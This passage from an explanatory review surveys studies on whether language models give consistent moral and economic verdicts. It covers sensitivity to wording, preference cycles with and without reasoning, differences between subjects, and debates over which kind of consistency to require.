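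The answers also change with differences in wording that should not matter. In *Right vs. Right* (2024), Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh asked 20 models about 1,730 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to tell a woman that her husband is cheating on her. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same choice in 96.1 per cent of the dilemmas when the two options swapped places, but in only 82.7 per cent across all four ways of asking the question. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that GPT-4o favoured turning the trolley almost every time under two wordings but often refused or gave no clear answer under others. OpenAI's reasoning models favoured turning it under every wording. GPT-4o already gave the utilitarian answer when it gave a clear one, so reasoning had made the answers firmer but no more utilitarian.

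Language models can give inconsistent verdicts even when told which moral theory to apply. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports inconsistency rates of up to 78 per cent with the scenario and theory unchanged. That figure comes from the most extreme setting in a study with few scenarios.

### Models that reason before they answer

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether reasoning makes a model's values more coherent. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it prefers the improved version to A, and A to B, but B to the improved version, its preferences form a cycle.

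The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable. They compared every version 20 times with each of 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it chose each version at least as often as any less desirable one.

| Model | Passed with reasoning off | Passed with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
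| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model considerably, helped Opus and Nemotron slightly, and made GLM-4.5 worse. When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time, so the failures did not arise from misunderstanding the seven versions.

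The pass rate is an imperfect measure of coherence. A model fails if it chooses a better version even one time fewer in 20 trials than a worse one. Yet a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes, even though improving the statement made no difference to its choice. Opus's rate of choosing a statement changed little from the worst version to the best, which may have helped its score. Reasoning also reduced the share of comparisons in which the GPT-5.4 models clearly responded to the improvements, from 77 to 66 per cent in the full-size model. Some of that model's apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from responding less to the improvements.

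Coherence also depended on the subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89 per cent of comparisons about life and species but only 43 per cent of those about religion. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), by contrast, religion was the most predictable subject. A single ranking for each of seven models correctly predicted 94 per cent of choices it had not been fitted to, and 99 per cent for religion. The results are compatible because a ranking can predict choices among a fixed list of outcomes without predicting how a model will choose when someone alters one of them.

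More capable models may be more consistent, but the evidence is mixed. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that cycles became rarer as capability increased, with a correlation of −0.67 on one set of questions. On a second set, the correlation was a statistically insignificant −0.25 once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured one position. Ajayi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the larger GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning.

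Models seem to be more consistent in economic choices than in moral ones. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), researchers in 2023 tested GPT-3.5's spending decisions with GARP, the test that Guzmán and colleagues applied to the war dilemma. GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on an index where 1 means perfect consistency. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores of 0.957 to 1 for newer models, but it also found that irrelevant options affected their choices, so a model can avoid cycles and still be menu-dependent.

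The corresponding moral test gave weaker results. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024), nine of 39 models were more consistent than at least 90 per cent of simulated random choosers, while about four would be expected to do so well by chance. Those models are now old. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the prompt, model and version, and don't show that a model has stable preferences.

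### Which kind of consistency to ask for

Wasson and colleagues suggest that the right standard depends on how a model is used. Where a protocol governs high-stakes decisions, a model should perhaps apply one ranking almost every time. For a model with many different users, they cite a proposal by Julia Haas and colleagues that it should accommodate several acceptable sets of moral commitments. A mixture of rankings would do this in a sense, but on its own it leaves to chance which ranking a user gets. Two people who ask whether to spare the child or the doctor could get opposite advice and be unable to find out why. A model that chose the ranking according to the user's own values, or explained both rankings, would be easier to defend.

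A third view is that verdicts should respond to context. Wasson and colleagues accept that a model might reasonably rank values differently when the wrongs are more severe, and they leave moral experts to decide when that is reasonable. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) treats uniformity as a defect. It rated models' explanations by their stage of moral development and found almost the same level across six dilemmas, from 5.28 for a case about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. People's reasoning varies more between dilemmas. If a model gives the same kind of explanation for every question, its consistency is not evidence that it considered the details.

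These three views conflict less than they seem to, because all of them allow verdicts to differ when the cases differ in a morally relevant way, which can include the severity of a wrong. Whether a wrong appears as "1" or "2" is morally irrelevant, so the reversals that Wasson and colleagues found are faults on all three views.

A model can pass a consistency test and still give wrong verdicts. Ajayi and colleagues distinguish coherent values from reasonable ones and argue that a machine needs both before people can trust it. In the human Moral Machine answers, the minority ranking puts saving doctors and executives above saving children and pregnant women, and it is as transitive as the majority ranking. A model that always followed the minority ranking would pass all three of Wasson and colleagues' tests.
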